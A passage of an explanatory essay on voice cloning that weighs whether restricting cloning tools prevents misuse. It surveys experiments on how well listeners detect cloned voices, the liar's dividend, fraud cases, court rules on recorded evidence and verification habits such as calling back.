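*B* × (1 − *s*)

harmful uses. The inevitability argument assumes that *s* is close to one. If a consent check blocks 1,000 attempts and 900 of them succeed elsewhere, it still prevents 100. In 2018, when there were fewer easy alternatives, *s* was presumably lower than in 2025, when a fraudster whom Descript turned away could go to any of four companies that asked only for a declaration. It is probably also lower for a bored teenager than for a criminal gang. So a restriction that only one company adopts becomes less useful as alternatives spread, and it would become more useful if all the main services had to adopt it.

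Nobody seems to have measured *s*. The best opportunity was probably early 2023, when ElevenLabs restricted its cloning tool. The restriction prevented misuse if the total number of abusive clips fell and stayed down, but only moved it elsewhere if other tools soon made up the difference. To tell which happened, researchers would need to identify the tool behind each fake, as audio experts did with the Biden calls, because a count of ElevenLabs clips alone would miss those made with other tools. They could also compare countries before and after one of them made consent checks compulsory.

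Restraint might also have given people time to build defences, and this evidence would have little bearing on that. Some institutions were slow to use the time they had. In March 2024, almost seven years after Lyrebird's launch, OpenAI was still urging an end to voice-based authentication for bank accounts.

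## Whether knowing about fake voices protects people

Doubting all recordings equally causes more errors than it prevents when fakes are rare. In a hypothetical set of 100 recordings, 10 of them fake, a warning might reduce the share people believe from 90 to 70 per cent among both real and fake recordings. People would then believe 2 fewer fakes, but also 18 fewer real recordings. The warning may still be worthwhile if being deceived is much worse than doubting something true.

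Let *f* be the share of recordings that are fake, *a* the fall in belief in fakes, and *b* the fall in belief in genuine recordings. If believing a fake does *w* times as much harm as rejecting a genuine recording, the warning reduces the total harm when

*w* × *f* × *a* > (1 − *f*) × *b*

In the example, *a* and *b* are both 0.2, so *w* has to be more than 9. If the warning had made people better judges, so that belief in genuine recordings fell by only 2 percentage points, *w* would have to be more than 0.9. Experiments can measure *a* and *b*, but *w* depends on what the listener has at stake.

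### Telling a clone from a real voice

Listeners were fairly good at detecting fake voices made with older software. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played genuine and synthetic clips, in English or Mandarin, to 529 people. About half judged one clip at a time, and they recognised 73 per cent of the fakes and 67.8 per cent of the genuine clips. But each language had only one speaker, and the synthesis method was already dated.

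Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs' commercial cloning tool to copy the voices of 220 speakers. In one test, 304 people heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. They did not know that any of the voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They rarely confused two real speakers with similar voices, so they were not just answering "same" every time.

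In a second test, 300 other people knew that some clips were artificial and had to pick them out. They correctly identified 67.4 per cent of the real clips and 60.8 per cent of the clones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. These listeners did not know the speakers and mostly heard a few seconds of speech. A mother knows her daughter's voice much better, but a fraudster will also try to frighten the mother.

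Clones did even better in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). Fifty British listeners heard 40 real voices and 40 ElevenLabs clones, and called 62 per cent of the real voices and 58 per cent of the clones human. In a repeat with 50 more people and some extra artificial voices, the figures were 72 and 70 per cent. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and background noise from every clip, which took away some clues listeners might have used.

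The experiments also show that fakes can damage trust in real voices. Listeners who heard 40 real recordings mixed with good clones called 62 per cent of the real ones human, compared with 81 per cent for another group who heard the same recordings mixed with less convincing artificial voices. The good clones presumably made people second-guess themselves.

Something similar may be happening over time. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated an online listening game from 2021 with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems. Players recognised fakes about as well as before, but were right about only 64.1 per cent of genuine clips, down from 72.7. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real speech, but their comparison cannot establish why accuracy on genuine clips fell. The players chose to take part, and the clips were different. Better fakes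 could also have caused the second-guessing that Lavan and colleagues saw, even if players' attitudes outside the game had not changed.

The table shows the percentages of genuine and fake clips that listeners believed were genuine in each test. The difference between the two percentages is zero if listeners cannot tell the clips apart, as in the invented example, and 100 points if they never make a mistake.

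| Test | Genuine clips believed (%) | Fakes believed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening game, 2021 | 72.7 | 27.1 | 45.6 |
| Mai and colleagues | 67.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 67.4 | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| Lavan and colleagues, repeat | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 64.1 | 28.8 | 35.3 |
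| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 64.1 | 38.7 | 25.4 |

In both results for ordinary clips from commercial tools, listeners believed about 39 per cent of the fakes. All these people were listening for fakes or at least paying close attention, so someone who answers the phone while cooking would probably do worse.

Only one of these experiments used scam scripts. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, had human speakers and AI voices read the same phone scripts, including "uh" and "um". Their 22 participants were right 37.5 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. The exact figure means little with so few people and only 16 clips, and the voices were generic rather than copies of particular people.

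### Training and warnings

People may need practice at spotting clones, because being told that clones exist is the weakest form of awareness. Mai and colleagues played five labelled fakes to half their participants before the test. This raised accuracy, weighted by confidence, by 3.84 percentage points, but replaying a clip did not help.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, gave 30 Mandarin speakers about twelve minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI". Afterwards the listeners were slightly better at telling human from AI speech in new sentences, but the improvement could have been due to chance. Their answers also shifted, apparently towards calling more sentences AI, possibly because two thirds of the training recordings were artificial and taught them to expect fakes. After the training, scalp electrodes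 recorded different brain responses to human and artificial speech, so a longer course might help.

Immediate feedback may work better. In Müller and Choong's game, which revealed the answer after every clip, accuracy was 67 per cent in the first five rounds and 71 per cent among people who had played more than fifteen. Some of that small gain may come from weaker players giving up, and few members of the public will ever do such an exercise.

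The closest test of what Lyrebird hoped to achieve used video. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) showed 1,396 Americans a video of an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some saw the real recording and others a computer-faked version. Half of each group first read a warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

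The warning raised people's suspicion of the fake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and their suspicion of the real recording by 0.73 points. In a second experiment, 1,925 people watched genuine footage from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. The clip was judged fake by 24.2 per cent of viewers who saw no warning and 34.6 per cent of those who did. Warned viewers were also 14.1 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

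This is close to the invented example, in which people become more suspicious without judging any better. But the warning appeared directly above the clip, and someone who read about voice cloning a month ago might hardly react. Ternovski and colleagues also caution that other ways of informing people could work better, and there is some evidence for that. A researcher writing in the Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting AI-generated video and audio of politicians. For Lyrebird's purposes, such lessons would also have to preserve people's trust in genuine clips.

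### False claims that a recording is fake

Suspicion of genuine recordings also increases the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that measured it with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a real story about a politician making an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as false.

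After written stories, the lie raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Lying also helped a politician more than apologising did. After videos, the lie produced a significant gain in only one of four comparisons.

None of the five experiments used sound alone, so the results for audio could resemble those for text or those for video. A faked scandal seems to persuade people about equally well in any format. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes an experiment in which over 40 per cent of a representative sample believed an invented scandal on video, a share no higher than for text or audio. That experiment measured belief in fakes and did not test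 whether a denial works.

Chesney and Citron predicted that the liar's dividend would grow as the public learned about deepfakes, and Schiff and colleagues found slight evidence for this. The only denial that worked against video was in their November 2022 experiment, when 8 per cent of participants had never heard of deepfakes. In their first experiment, in February 2021, 22 per cent had never heard of them, and no denial worked against video. But the later experiment took place just after an election, when people may have been keener to defend their own side.

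People dismissed real recordings as fake before Lyrebird's launch. Early in 2017, Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, called recordings of his insulting remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic.

### The dangers Lyrebird named

Lyrebird's 2017 page had warned of fraud, misled diplomats and other harm from stolen identities. In 2019 the head of a British company sent €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier because he thought his boss was on the phone. A year later a caller who sounded like a company director asked a bank manager in Hong Kong to transfer $35 million. Mai and colleagues write that the manager sent $400,000 before he realised something was wrong, but Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, put the transfers at over $35 million in what seems to be the same case.

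National totals are even harder to interpret. For 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported about $893 million in losses from complaints that mentioned AI, out of nearly $21 billion for all internet crime. The $893 million covers all kinds of AI, including faked investment advertisements, so cloned voices account for only part of it. It also omits losses from victims who never complained or who still do not know the voice was artificial.

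In 2025, somebody imitated US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in text and voice messages. The State Department told its embassies that the impostor had contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. Officials said the attempts had failed.

The fake Biden calls to New Hampshire voters in January 2024 show how cheap impersonation had become. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, paid a magician $150 to make the audio with ElevenLabs, whose cloning service cost as little as $5 a month, according to Barrington and colleagues. Kramer was fined $6 million, and the telephone company that carried the calls had to pay $1 million.

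A fake voice can hurt someone other than the person who hears it. Sharma and colleagues mention a high school athletic director who cloned his principal's voice to fabricate racist remarks. The principal could not protect himself by listening carefully. He had to rely on other people doubting what they heard, so a sceptical public would help in cases like his. In *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) collected 35 incidents involving artificial speech from 2019 to 2023. They describe callers who used synthetic voices to report false bomb threats and send police to schools, hospitals and private homes. Public awareness does little for the people inside, since the police cannot ignore a bomb threat just because the voice might be artificial.

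### Recordings in court

The founders expected cloning to weaken recordings as evidence. To play a recording for a jury in an American federal court, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. A witness who knows the speaker's voice can provide that evidence. The 80 per cent figure from Barrington and colleagues suggests that such a witness could honestly mistake a clone for the speaker.

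The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence has considered two changes. Proposed Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025, would apply the reliability standard for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. It concerns openly machine-made material, such as a program's analysis of data, and would not cover a forged phone call. The committee drafted a separate rule for forgeries and kept it in reserve. Under that rule, anyone who called a recording fake would first have to produce evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely genuine than not. A rule published in August 2025 cannot normally take effect before December 2027, so in late 2026 the courts are still using the older test.

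The draft's first step is meant to stop people from casting doubt on recordings without evidence. Tesla's lawyers did this in 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The dead man's family wanted to question Elon Musk about statements in a recorded 2016 interview. The lawyers would not confirm that the recording was genuine, because Musk was often the subject of deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling", since it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for recorded statements.

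The authorities can make the same mistake without meaning to deceive anyone. Ternovski and colleagues describe how police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of faking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no sign of manipulation, and the officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye".

### Habits and institutions

A defender of Lyrebird can accept the results of all these experiments and reply that they test the wrong skill. People don't need to recognise a clone by ear if they call back, use a family password agreed in advance, or ask a question that only the real person could answer.

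Such habits make *w* very large in the formula. A man who doubts his real daughter loses a minute ringing her back, but he may lose his savings if he believes a fake one. It is then sensible to be suspicious of every call, even if nearly all of them are genuine.

People have stopped some frauds without needing to hear anything wrong with the voice. The British executive targeted in 2019 refused a second payment because the call came from an Austrian number and a promised reimbursement had not arrived, The Wall Street Journal reported. In 2024, according to Bloomberg, a Ferrari executive asked a caller imitating the company's chief executive which book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up. The Ferrari executive reportedly had also noticed something odd about the voice.

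Two of the listening experiments also support getting more speech from a caller. Mai and colleagues found that people who heard a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence picked out the fake 85.6 per cent of the time. A family receiving a call cannot arrange that comparison, but they can keep the caller talking. In a small follow-up by Barrington and colleagues, with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7 per cent for scripted clips and 76.7 per cent for unscripted ones, so they suggest asking open-ended questions. This advice may stop working, because a program that generates its own replies can also produce long answers that sound unscripted.

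Stories of foiled frauds are encouraging, but they are poor evidence of how often people check. Nobody seems to have run the obvious trial, in which a bank teaches a random half of its customers to call back, places simulated scam calls to all of them, and counts how many pay. The trial would also have to count how many refuse genuine requests. Without it, it is unclear how many people who have heard of voice cloning would remember to check when a crying relative asks for money.

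Institutions can protect people who have never heard of voice cloning. A bank that drops voice login protects all its customers, and only its security staff need to know why.

Calling back does not help with a leaked recording of a politician, because the politician has a strong reason to lie. Listeners then depend on journalists and forensic experts to examine the recording. Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check could cancel what a politician gained by falsely calling something fake.
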